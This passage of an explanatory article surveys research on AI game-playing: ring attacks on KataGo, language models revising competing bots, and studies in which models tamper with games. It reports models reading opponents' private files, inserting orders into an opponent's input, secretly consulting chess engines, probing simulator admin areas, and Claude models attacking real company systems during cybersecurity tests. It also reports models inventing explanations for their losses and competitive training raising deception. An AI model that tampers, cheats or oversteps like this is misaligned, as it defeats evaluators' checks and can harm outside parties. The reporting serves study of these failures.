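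*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that an attacker could also badly weaken self-play agents in small poker games by removing some of their legal moves, and that the agents did not recover with longer training. This attack is less relevant to a tournament, where an opponent normally can't remove a player's legal moves.

KataGo has changed since the tests. It has offered larger networks since May 2024, and by August 2026 it had released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an article by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the transformers play better at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. The article is about analysing ordinary games, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against the new networks. The 2024 transformer failed such a test, but it was much weaker and had far less training. As of December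 2026, it is therefore unknown how easily someone could exploit the strongest Go programs, and no published defence has held up against newly trained attackers.

### When a rare loss matters

Losses like these hardly ever happen in normal play. Wu estimates that large rings in danger of capture occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and among top professionals a notable case comes up only every few years. Even if KataGo lost every such game, its overall win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the weakness matters little to people who use it to practise or review ordinary games.

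That estimate assumes opponents aren't trying to make a ring. If one opponent in 1,000 used the attack and won 97% of the time, it would cause about as many losses as all the natural rings in this pessimistic calculation. In a tournament with a prize, most serious entrants would use it once they knew about it. The rarity of natural rings also helps explain why the weakness existed, since self-play has almost nothing to correct in a method of counting liberties that works in more than 99.9% of games.

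Another objection in the LessWrong discussion was that it was misleading to say people had beaten KataGo, because finding the attack took a large share of the computing power used to train the program. That is a fair description of the discovery, but only the first attacker needs that computing power. Pelrine needed only a set of game records to learn the method.

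## Language models that write competing bots

The first ring attack on KataGo took thousands of GPU-days to find, because the adversary learned by adjusting a neural network over a huge number of games. A language model can work with far fewer games, because it can read the record of a lost match, guess why its bot lost and rewrite the code. Since late 2025, researchers have run tournaments in which models rewrite their bots round after round to compete against one another's bots and against programs written by people.

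### How a model revises its bot

The most detailed account of the method comes from Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, which they later revised. Each round of a CodeClash tournament has four steps:

1. Each model edits its own bot by typing commands into a terminal. It has up to 30 turns, in which it can also read the game's documentation, write tests and run practice games.
2. The tournament software checks that the bots work. If only one does, its author wins the round.
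3. The software plays the bots against each other, usually 1,000 times, and the bot that wins more games wins the round.
4. The software copies the results and logs into each model's folder, and the next round begins.

The models take no part in the games. They keep nothing from earlier rounds except what they have saved in their folders, and they normally don't have access to the opponent's code.

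Eight models from five companies played one another in six games, including Core War, poker and a tank battle called RoboCode. Each pair met in ten tournaments per game, with 15 rounds in each tournament, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If two models have ratings *A* and *B*, the first one's chance of beating the second is:

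1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

| | Core War | Halite | Poker | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 | 1389 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 | 1360 |
| o3 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 | 1343 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 1186 | 978 | 1125 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly came first. When the researchers resampled the results many times, it kept first place in 84% to 90% of the samples, depending on the method. The order also depended heavily on the game. By the formula, Sonnet 4.5 would win about 93% of Core War tournaments against GPT-5 but only 12% of poker tournaments.

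### Recovering from a loss

Models that lost a round usually lost the next one too. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but fewer than a third of those that came right after a loss. o3 won 65% overall and 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. Yang, Lieret and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't rethink a failing strategy.

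The figures probably make the models look worse than they were, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. Each round also consists of 1,000 games, so a bot that wins 55% of single games will win more than 99% of rounds. If neither model changed its code, the loser would almost never recover. By that standard, Sonnet 4.5 recovered fairly often after a single loss, although in some cases the opponent may have damaged its own bot. A cleaner test would be to freeze the winner's code and see whether the loser could catch up.

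### What the models did with the logs

The editing sessions give more direct evidence. The researchers had GPT-5 read records of the sessions and answer a fixed set of questions. They compared its answers on 100 sessions with those of three people.

Most edits by the two Claude models had a possible basis in something the model had seen during the session, such as a log in which its snake ran out of food. Every other model made edits with no such basis in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%.

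Models also made up reasons for their losses. Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported explanation for a loss in more than 17% of all rounds, and in 46% of rounds of BattleSnake, a game of snakes on a grid. Typically, a model read only the first lines of a log and stopped long before the moment that decided the game.

Most models often left their changes untested, even though their instructions suggested practice games and unit tests (short programs that check one behaviour). Sonnet 4.5 tested its edits in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only about 20%.

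It is unclear how much these habits hurt the models' results. o3 rarely grounded or tested its edits, yet it came third, close behind the leaders. An edit based on general knowledge of a game counts as ungrounded here but may still be good. o3 also changed only about 51 lines a round, while the Claude models usually changed more than 400, so it may have broken less code.

The models seldom reused the tools they saved, though doing so could have helped them learn across rounds. In an average tournament, Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files and never touched 18 of them after the round in which it wrote them. In one BattleSnake tournament it wrote 13 scripts, most of which ran the same analysis on different log files.

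Training might change such habits. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) describes training a smaller model on a stronger model's editing sessions, rewritten so that each action follows an observation and a stated reason.

### When models can read the opponent's code

In one variant, each model received a copy of its opponent's code from the previous round. Three models played ten tournaments against each of the other two:

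| | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from the normal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The game was almost certainly Halite, in which bots compete for territory. The paper's appendix lists it as Halite, but the main text lists it as Core War. Under the normal rules, GPT-5 won most of its rounds against these two opponents, which fits its high Halite rating but not its Core War rating, 442 points below Sonnet 4.5's.

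GPT-5 won most often but read least, so frequent reading was not enough to win. The changes in the last column are harder to interpret because each model played only 20 tournaments, and rounds in the same tournament tend to have similar results. An increase of 7.8 points could easily be luck.

### Six models in one match

The researchers also ran 20 Core War tournaments with six models at once. The ranking barely changed, but the results were more volatile. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% in two-player Core War. Tournament winners took 28.6% of the points on average, compared with 78.0% in the two-player game.

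Having more players would produce some of this difference even if the models behaved the same way. If each round's winner were picked at random, the winner would change 83% of the time with six players and 50% with two. Six-player matches were more volatile even relative to those rates. The winners' smaller share is weaker evidence of a difference in behavior, since it was about 1.7 times an equal share with six players and 1.6 times with two.

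### No reported exploits

The CodeClash appendices describe no exploits of the rules or the game engine. They mention that models sometimes modified the logs, but these were copies in the model's own folder. Changing them couldn't alter a result, though it could mislead the same model in a later round. The software copied the bots to a separate container, an isolated environment, and ran the games there.

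This is only weak evidence that the models played fair, because the researchers asked GPT-5 about testing, false claims and the reasons for edits, but not about cheating.

### Against programs written by people

To compare models with people, Yang, Lieret and colleagues chose RobotRumble, in which two teams of robots fight on a grid. Sonnet 4.5, the highest-rated model in that game, played ten tournaments against gigachad, the best open-source bot on the game's public leaderboard in October 2025. Sonnet 4.5 had 15 rounds in each tournament to find a weakness in gigachad's code, which never changed. It won none of the 150 rounds and none of the 37,500 games in them.

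Every version of the model's bot scored zero, so the scores gave no indication of whether an edit had helped. Something similar happened in the disengaged populations of the numbers game. Three closed-source bots, also written by humans, ranked above Gigachad, the best by nearly 700 Elo points.

The experiment covered one model, one game and one human-written bot. The summary of *CodeClash* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, concludes more broadly that even the best models fall well short of experienced human programmers. The revised paper supports this somewhat better, because it adds ladders of ranked human-written programs for RobotRumble and Core War. A model starts from a human-written program and moves up after each win. No model reached the top of either ladder, and giving three of the models better editing tools changed their positions by at most two places.

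Yet the Core War warriors that Kumar and colleagues evolved did increasingly well against unfamiliar programs written by humans. The search algorithm that evolved them tested every edit in battle. In CodeClash, the model had to test its own edits, and if it didn't, a harmful edit went straight into the next round.

### A model that got worse after seeing its results

LLM Skirmish, a smaller benchmark published in February 2026, includes a case in which performance declined after feedback. Five models wrote bots for a real-time strategy game in which each side builds units and tries to destroy the other's base. Each tournament had five rounds, and from the second round on, models could read the results of their previous matches.

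Each model wrote 25 bots over five tournaments. The organisers then played all 125 bots against one another in 7,750 matches. Because every bot faced the same opponents, the results show whether a model's later bots were better than its earlier ones, regardless of how much its rivals had improved.

Four of the models improved by 6 to 20 percentage points between the first round and the last. Gemini 3 Pro's first-round bots won 70% of their matches, the highest rate of any model, but its bots from rounds two to five won only 15%, the lowest.

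The organisers suspect context rot, in which a model's work gets worse as its prompt fills with text. Gemini 3 Pro loaded more of its past results into its prompt before submitting a new bot than the other models did. The organisers also suggest that the editing software may not have suited the model. Or Gemini 3 Pro may have abandoned a good, simple plan. Its first-round bots were about a quarter as long as those of the two leading models, and they won by sending cheap fighters straight at the enemy base. Extra code could do harm, since a fifth-round bot that GPT-5.2 wrote with 39 helper functions finished in the bottom tenth of the field. To test whether loading past results hurt Gemini 3 Pro's work, the organisers would have to let it write later bots without them.

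### Models at the top of human ladders

By October 2026, models were beating entire fields of human-written programs. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AAArena, a benchmark that uses 12 games from a student programming competition at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs that people had entered over the years.

A model gets the rules, documentation and the human-written program ranked 40th, but not the code of any other opponent. It can play up to 128 small matches against opponents of its choice and study detailed replays. It can also request up to 16 full evaluations, in which its bot plays the whole pool and receives a rating, a rank and its result against each opponent. Its final score is the highest rating it reaches.

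The researchers ran each of seven models three times per game and reported the median. The strongest was Claude Opus 5.5:

| Game | Human programs | Size of rules | Opus 5.5's rank | Best rank among the other six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 44 | 1,127 | 1 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 141 | 1,538 | 1 | 3 |
| Rollman | 64 | 1,539 | 1 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 112 | 1,823 | 1 | 1 |
| AntWar | 114 | 2,160 | 5 | 5 |
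| LostSpace | 111 | 2,297 | 1 | 2 |
| AquaWar | 170 | 2,531 | 1 | 1 |
| Generals | 197 | 2,683 | 10 | 10 |
| Dorado | 323 | 4,241 | 2 | 2 |
| Miracle | 253 | 4,391 | 6 | 18 |
| LOTA | 200 | 4,513 | 15 | 22 |
| AntWar2 | 191 | 6,368 | 5 | 6 |

Opus 5.5 came first on six ladders, and no model came first on the other six. Even there, it never finished lower than 15th. (It used Anthropic's own coding software, Claude Code, while the others used OpenAI's Codex, so the table doesn't compare the models alone.)

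The progress since CodeClash is large, but better models may not account for all of it. AAArena's models worked in one continuous session, chose their opponents and kept their best version if a later one failed. In CodeClash, models kept no memory between sessions and had to play their latest code. The human opponents also differed, with student entries in one contest and a leading bot from a public leaderboard in the other.

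The size of the rules is the number of elements in a formal description of the game. Models topped five of the six games with the shortest descriptions and only one of the six with the longest, so Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble turning complicated rules into good strategies. The number of human competitors could also explain this result. The six games with the shortest descriptions have an average of 98 human programs each, compared with 222 for the six with the longest, and a larger field is likely to contain more strong entries. Short rules also don't make a game easy to play well, since Go has only 501 elements by the same count.

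### Which feedback helped

The process worked best in the game Dorado, where players mine gold, recruit heroes and try to destroy each other's base. GLM-5.3, one of the seven models, started at rank 41. A mine yields gold only at the rate of its fastest miner, so sending several heroes to one mine is wasteful. GLM-5.3 spread its heroes out and kept track of when each mine was open, which brought it to rank 14. It then concentrated its upgrades on two heroes and rose to third, and more cautious counterattacks took it to second. Some other changes dropped the bot to ranks 43 and 46, but the model went back to its best version each time.

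The researchers used GLM-5.3 to compare four ways of choosing opponents for the small matches, in three of the games:

- The model chose its own opponents. This worked best in Miracle.
- The model started at rank 30 and moved up to stronger opponents. This worked best in Pacman and AntWar.
- The software drew opponents at random.
- The model faced only the top four. This gave the lowest rating in all three games.

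The poor result for the top four makes sense if a model learns little from repeated heavy defeats, as in the matches against gigachad. But the evidence is weak because results varied widely between runs. In the opponent comparison, GLM-5.3 reached rank 4 in Pacman with opponents it chose itself, tested four at a time. In another comparison with apparently identical settings, it reached rank 1, with a rating 607 points higher. The gap between choosing its own opponents and climbing the ladder was only 31 points. Even if the choice of opponents made no difference, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that one of the four methods came last in all three games.

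Detailed replays seemed to matter more than the choice of opponents. When the researchers told GLM-5.3 only whether it had won each small match, it finished 11th in Pacman, 22nd in AntWar and 23rd in Miracle. With replays, it finished first, ninth and 15th. Unlike many of the CodeClash models, it apparently got useful information from the records of its games.

More feedback of the same kind did little. The researchers tripled both budgets in four games where GLM-5.3 had fallen short:

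| Game | Rank with the normal budget | Rank with three times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Generals | 17 | 17 |
| Miracle | 26 | 19 |
| LOTA | 22 | 22 |
| AntWar2 | 9 | 6 |

They also tried giving the model replays of other programs' matches instead of its own. In Miracle it reached rank 15, compared with 26 in the main experiment. They suggest that replays of other programs can help a model get past a plateau. But GLM-5.3 also reached rank 15 in Miracle with replays of its own matches, in the run with detailed replays mentioned above. In AntWar it did worse with other programs' replays, finishing 19th instead of fifth.

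### General skill or fit to the pool

AAArena uses the same unchanging set of human-written programs for both feedback and the final score. A model can therefore climb a ladder by improving its bot's general play or by tuning the bot to those particular opponents. Yang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure how the bots would do against new opponents. The same problem arose with the trained prisoner's dilemma bots.

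Some of the edits in Dorado probably reflect general skill. Spreading miners out, for example, follows from the rules and should help against almost anyone. Other edits are harder to judge. GLM-5.3 raised the penalty for crowding a mine from 600 to 2,000 and then to 5,000, but the best value may depend on the opponents. Most of the final bots contained many such choices. On average, hand-written rules and scoring formulas made up 79% of their decision code, and few of the bots simulated future moves.

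The scoring adds two smaller problems. A model's final score is its best result from up to 16 evaluations, so a lucky evaluation can raise its rank. The rating also depends only on the total score against the pool, so a win over the weakest program counts as much as a win over the leader. A bot can therefore finish first while losing to the best human program, just as Tit for Tat won its tournaments without outscoring anyone in a match.

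The organisers could separate general skill from fit to particular opponents by dividing each pool in two, using one half for feedback and the other for the final score. Since some people entered several versions of a program, all of one person's entries would have to go in the same half. EvoPolicyGym, a benchmark in which programs play without opponents, already hides its validation results from the model.

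### Copying from rivals

A model that can read its rivals' code can also climb the rankings by copying the best bot. This is a concern in CATArena, a benchmark in which models revise their programs over several rounds. Yang, Liu and colleagues report that each model receives both the tournament logs and the other models' code. If a weak model's bot improves, the model may have learned from its losses or borrowed a rival's strategy. Rerunning the tournament with the code hidden would help distinguish the two.

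Human programmers also learn by reading good code, so borrowing isn't necessarily a fault. But a tournament among copies is a poor test of strength, because the copies share the original's weaknesses and are unlikely to expose them.

Two other contests limit this problem in different ways. ProxyWar evaluates programs that models write for games and includes a stage in which the models repair their code. Danassis and Goel's 2025 contest set models' programs against those of graduate students. In one condition, the models refined their programs through self-play, which gave them no rival's code to copy. Because the students wrote their programs separately, those programs can reveal weaknesses that all of a model's own versions share.

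## Language models that tamper with the game

CodeClash ran its matches in a separate container, where the competing models could not reach the referee software. Other researchers have told a model to win a game and left some of the game's files within its reach. In these tests, the model plays the game itself instead of writing a bot. The agents in hide-and-seek found faults in their simulator by trial and error, but a language model can open a file, work out what it does and use it on the first attempt.

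### The chess experiments of 2025

In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues had language models play chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human player, and gave them access to the game's files. Their paper, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, reports that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often tampered with the game by default instead of trying to win by playing normally. Ordinary chat models did so only when the prompt nudged them toward it.

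Critics thought the word "hacking" was unfair. The researchers had told the models to win, given them access to the files, and not forbidden them to make changes. A programmer who wanted to see how Stockfish handles a lost position might make the same edit, and nobody would mind. The experiment showed that models would edit the game's files, but not whether they were ignoring what the researchers wanted or had misunderstood it.

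### Planted opportunities in two-player games

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built a broader test from TextArena, an open-source collection of text games. Their version, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, came out in May 2026. It includes eight two-player games, among them Battleship, a blind auction and several negotiations. In each game the model under test has a set of simulated files with space for notes and summaries of past matches. The researchers planted two opportunities among them:

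- a file that contains both players' private instructions, which the model can read
- a file whose contents the software shows to the opponent every turn, which the model can edit

Each of the eight games has two opportunities, for a total of 16 settings. The researchers know where they put the files, so the software can automatically record when a model uses one. In the chess experiments, a language model had to read the transcripts and judge what had happened.

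Twelve models took part, with five runs planned per game. In each run, a model played three games and remembered the earlier ones. The table shows the share of runs in which a model used an opportunity at least once.

| Model | Read the opponent's instructions | Altered the opponent's input |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 28.6% | 0% |
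| GPT-5 Codex | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 25.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Five others, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 17.5% | 3.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of the 3.8% average, and the other eleven models average 1.3%. The percentages are consistent with about 35 runs per model, so a rate of 2.9% is a single run. Models with a rate of zero may still tamper occasionally, since a model that tampers in 8% of runs would have about a 5% chance of not tampering in any of 35 runs.

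o3 used neither opportunity, although it had often tampered in the chess experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a clean record here, but it exploited planted bugs in 36% of its runs in single-player games. A model's behaviour in one game is evidently a poor guide to what it will do in another.

Altering the opponent's input is an engine exploit, because it changes what the game software delivers. Reading the instructions is harder to classify. The prompt required models to follow the game's rules, but it also mentioned the files, and the rules did not specify which ones were off limits. A model looking for the match summaries could open the wrong file by accident or out of curiosity. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, and left the prompt ambiguous on purpose because real instructions seldom list everything a model must not do. LessWrong's Darwin Game even supplied the opponent's source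 code as part of the contest.

A model's use of the information is better evidence of intent. In a game about splitting two dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro read its opponent's instructions and learned that the opponent needed only 50 cents and had invented a reason to ask for more. It then called out the lie and proposed to keep $1.50. In another run, it planned to insert an order telling the opponent to accept any offer, even nothing. In some games, models won more often after taking an opportunity to tamper, but in others they could not turn it into a win.

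### What raised and lowered the rates

Roth and colleagues also ran separate experiments with five of the models. Only one experiment used two-player games. In the others, a model played alone and could read a file that contained the answer, exploit a bug in the game's code, or both.

| Change | Games | Effect on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Three single-player games | Rose for most models |
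| Instruction to follow the rules, or a ban on hacking | Three single-player games | Fell for all five models, but not to zero |
| Promises of reward, threats of punishment or replacement | Three single-player games | Little change |
| Answer file harder to find | Wordle only | Fell |
| Earlier use in the same run | Wordle only | Further use almost certain |
| Opponent described as weak or strong | Three two-player games | Little change |

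The researchers made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. They made the other two puzzles harder by adding disks to one and shuffling the tiles more in the other. A strong opponent also makes a game harder to win, so competition might raise the rate of tampering in the same way, but nobody tested that directly. The experiment with opponent descriptions can't settle the question, because the model always played a copy of itself, and the game was equally hard whether the prompt called the opponent "very weak" or "cutting-edge".

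A different description did change models' behavior in a chess test. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran a test by Dean Valentine in which the model could consult a chess engine during the game. The original prompt said the researchers wanted to measure the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed only this sentence, to say they wanted to measure its chess ability "with other players", and kept Stockfish as the opponent. GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to none.

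Each of those figures comes from only 20 games, but the drop for GPT-6 Astra is far too large to be chance. Phan and colleagues argue that the original sentence left the model's task unclear, because no model can beat the best engines by its own play. This supports critics of the 2025 experiments, in which the models also faced an engine they could not beat. It also suggests why Roth and colleagues saw so little effect from their descriptions, since even a "cutting-edge" language model is an opponent that another could plausibly beat.

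CheatBench's own chess and Go tests avoid the problem by starting the model in a favourable position and presenting the opponent, which is really Stockfish or KataGo, as another model in a tournament. The prompt says the tournament is meant to measure playing ability. It doesn't forbid outside help, and it encourages the model to look through files that reveal a way to get it. Asking for that help or changing the game's files counts as cheating. Although the games were winnable, GPT-6 Astra cheated in 25% of them, GPT-6 Sol in 82% and Grok 4.7 in all, while Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did.

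Telling models not to cheat has worked better on some than on others. Across CheatBench's ten types of task, most of which are not games, adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt lowered GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. With a milder reminder to do its own work, Gemini's score was 80%, slightly higher than with no instruction. In chess, Gemini still cheated in 87% of its games when the prompt said "Don't cheat!", while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped cheating completely. The chess results extend Roth and colleagues' finding about prohibition to a game with an opponent.

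To raise the pressure, Roth and colleagues told some models that another model would replace them if they lost. Unexpectedly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tampered less under higher pressure. The researchers have no explanation for this.

Roth and colleagues call tampering "addictive" because a model that had done it once almost always did it again. Their evidence comes from three models that each played 20 runs of ten Wordle games. A simpler explanation also fits, because models often needed several games to find the answer file and remembered where it was afterwards. Suppose a model would tamper in any game if it knew where the file was, but has only a 10% chance per game of finding it. Its tampering rate would be 10% in the first game and 100% in every game after it finds the file, with no change in its willingness to tamper. To test for a habit, the researchers could move the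 file after a model first uses it, or show a new model the file's location before it has ever tampered.

### Being willing to tamper and finding a way

In an ordinary tournament, tampering depends on three things:

chance of tampering = chance that an opportunity exists × chance that the model finds it × chance that it uses what it has found

The researchers set the first factor to 1 by planting an opportunity, and they affect the second by choosing where to put the file and what to say about it. The result can show that a model is willing to tamper, but not how often models would find a weakness unaided in a tournament whose organisers had tried to leave none.

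Even a comparison between models can be misleading, because a low rate may come from either of the last two factors. In the Wordle test where researchers varied how well they hid the answer, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run when the prompt told them where it was. They never read it when they had to find it themselves, even at the easiest level, where it was in their starting folder. An experiment with only the hidden versions would have made them look scrupulous. But a model could reasonably take being told the location as permission to look, so the 100% rate may overstate their willingness to break a rule.

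CheatBench records whether a model found the clues planted as bait, as well as whether it cheated. On four types of task other than games, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of these clues than three newer models did, and acted less often on those they found. The newer models' greater success at finding clues therefore explains only part of the increase in cheating. Training may explain some of the rest. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of models and found that reasoning training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%.

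A model might also recognize the bait as a test and behave better than usual. Phan and colleagues checked for this and found the opposite pattern. Models cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they voiced suspicion that their honesty was being tested, and in 62.3% of the other runs. This doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating, because finding the bait gives a model both more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat. The comparison also misses any suspicion that a model did not express.

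### Opportunities that nobody planted

Some evidence comes from a leak that researchers did not plant as bait. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models designed drones to survive a mission whose hazards followed hidden rules. The models could send out small batches of drones to learn those rules before submitting a final design. Some of their reports were suspiciously well informed, and the researchers discovered that the game software was revealing the scenario's hidden name, which hinted at the trap built into it.

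Thirteen models received the name. The share of final reports that repeated it ranged from 20% to 62% across models and was generally higher for stronger models. Chen and colleagues compared results with the name and after removing it. On the affected trials, the name raised drone survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points. For GLM-5.1, survival rose from 66% to 94%. The 94% is hard to explain by a hint alone, because the researchers calculate that even the best design should survive only 78% to 85% of the time.

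The name appeared in an ordinary game response, so a model could use it without looking for anything improper. A person who noticed such a clue would probably use it too. DeepSeek V4 Pro went further in a version of the test that gave it a command line. It explored parts of the simulator meant for administrators and obtained the experiment's true settings. In some sessions it also tried to restart the game after submitting a design that failed. The search was often wasted effort, because it used up steps and many runs ended without a valid design. The same model never cheated in CheatBench's board games, where it had no command line.

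*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) studies security exercises that, like CausalGame, have no opponent. A model has to find a secret piece of text by breaking into a practice system. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, planted no shortcuts, but 21 of 22 models took one at least once, and models tried to on 33.0% of tasks. Many of these attempts were web searches for published solutions, which the basic prompt did not forbid. Under the strictest prohibition, models tried shortcuts on only 8.5% of tasks, and the remaining attempts shifted from searching the web towards looking for the answer in the test system itself. Models honestly solved about as many tasks with the prohibition as without it, or more.

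These studies show that models find some opportunities to tamper without a researcher's help. The rates they report can't be applied to tournaments, because each rate depends on how many weaknesses the tested software had.

### Mistaking the limits of a game

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and did not say which systems belonged to the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its systems were reachable and it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but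 in most reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and in reruns stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had said in July that the models appeared to believe they were attacking simulated targets. It now attributes their behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

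## Language models trained by competing with each other

The models in the previous section had finished training before their games began, so tampering could win them a game but did not change them. When models compete during training, the training software adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to repeat whatever it did in the games it won. That can include habits that had nothing to do with winning.

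### From choosing bots to changing weights

In an evolutionary tournament, a win gives a bot a larger share of the pool, but its code stays the same. Reinforcement learning works on a single model, and the many different outputs it can produce for the same prompt take the place of the population. Training makes outputs that score above average more likely and the rest less likely. The effects can also spread further than in a bot tournament, because a model uses the same weights to play poker and to answer a maths question.

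In the simplest version, the model writes two answers, a judge picks one, and the model trains to imitate the winner. Suppose a share *p* of the answers has some trait, and an answer with the trait beats one without it with probability *q*. The trait's share among the winners is then:

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

Suppose a model writes sales pitches in pairs, and the pitch that sells better is picked from each pair. If 2% of the pitches contain an invented detail, and those pitches beat honest ones 70% of the time, 2.8% of the winners contain one. If invented details make no difference to sales, those pitches win 50% of the time and the share stays at 2%. Even if they always beat honest ones, the share could at most double.

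Biologists use a more general formula, the Price equation. Its basic form sets the change in a trait's average equal to the covariance between trait and score, divided by the average score. A trait therefore spreads if it tends to occur in high-scoring outputs, whether or not it caused the high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy model that learned to choose among a limited set of actions. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, not on the trait. The trait spread when better actions tended to have it and declined when worse ones did. If no action had the trait, training couldn't make it appear.

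### How self-play turns a win into a reward

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play on three small games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a negotiation. One model played both seats, with a prompt telling it which player it was, and wrote out its reasoning before each move. After the game, the winner's moves received a reward of +1 and the loser's −1, or both received 0 for a draw. The software then adjusted the model's weights to make the winner's reasoning and moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Because the model played against itself, its opponent improved whenever it did.

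Some player positions have an advantage, so the researchers subtracted the average result for a player's position in that game from each reward. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

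A relative score remains useful after a model has mastered a fixed test. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and learn only from the differences between their scores. If a model passes a test 99% of the time, eight attempts all get the same score 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. In a game without draws, eight matches between equal players all have the same winner less than 1% of the time.

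The signal can still run out. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so neither would learn anything more from playing. A steady signal also doesn't guarantee progress. At three points in training, the SPIRAL model won between 51% and 52% of its games against a version from 16 steps earlier. Steady improvement would produce such win rates, but so could a cycle like the one in the numbers game.

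### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers with short biographies, played by GPT-4o mini, chose the pitch they preferred, and the model trained on the majority's choice. El and Zou repeated this with campaign speeches and with social media posts about news articles. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source material.

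El and Zou then had the models write messages about 1,024 new items in each category and used GPT-4o to check them for five kinds of problem. The first columns of the table show how many messages had each problem before and after training with comments. The last column covers eight trained versions per problem, from two models, two training methods and two audiences. The second audience was described only by age, income and similar facts.

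| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Versions in which it rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% | 8 of 8 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% | 8 of 8 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% | 7 of 8 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% | 5 of 8 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% | 3 of 8 |

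The first three rows are fairly consistent, but the changes are small. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 to about 13 pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance if it were the only result. The paper's error margins come from repeating GPT-4o's check, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

The tests also measure honesty only roughly. GPT-4o checked for disinformation by looking for numbers that weren't in the source, so it would miss a lie without a number. A populist slogan such as "take back" may be divisive without being false. In one clear example of dishonesty, the trained model wrote a pitch for a watch case that praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone.

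El and Zou describe the pattern as a bargain in which models become more competitive but less aligned. Their sales results for Qwen don't fit this well. With the first audience, training with comments raised misrepresentation by 40% in relative terms, but the model's win rate against its untrained version was only half a percentage point above 50%. With the second audience, its win rate was almost eight points above 50%, and misrepresentation rose by only 6%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from one training method with a 14.0% rise in deception from the other, which makes the trade-off look clearer than it was.

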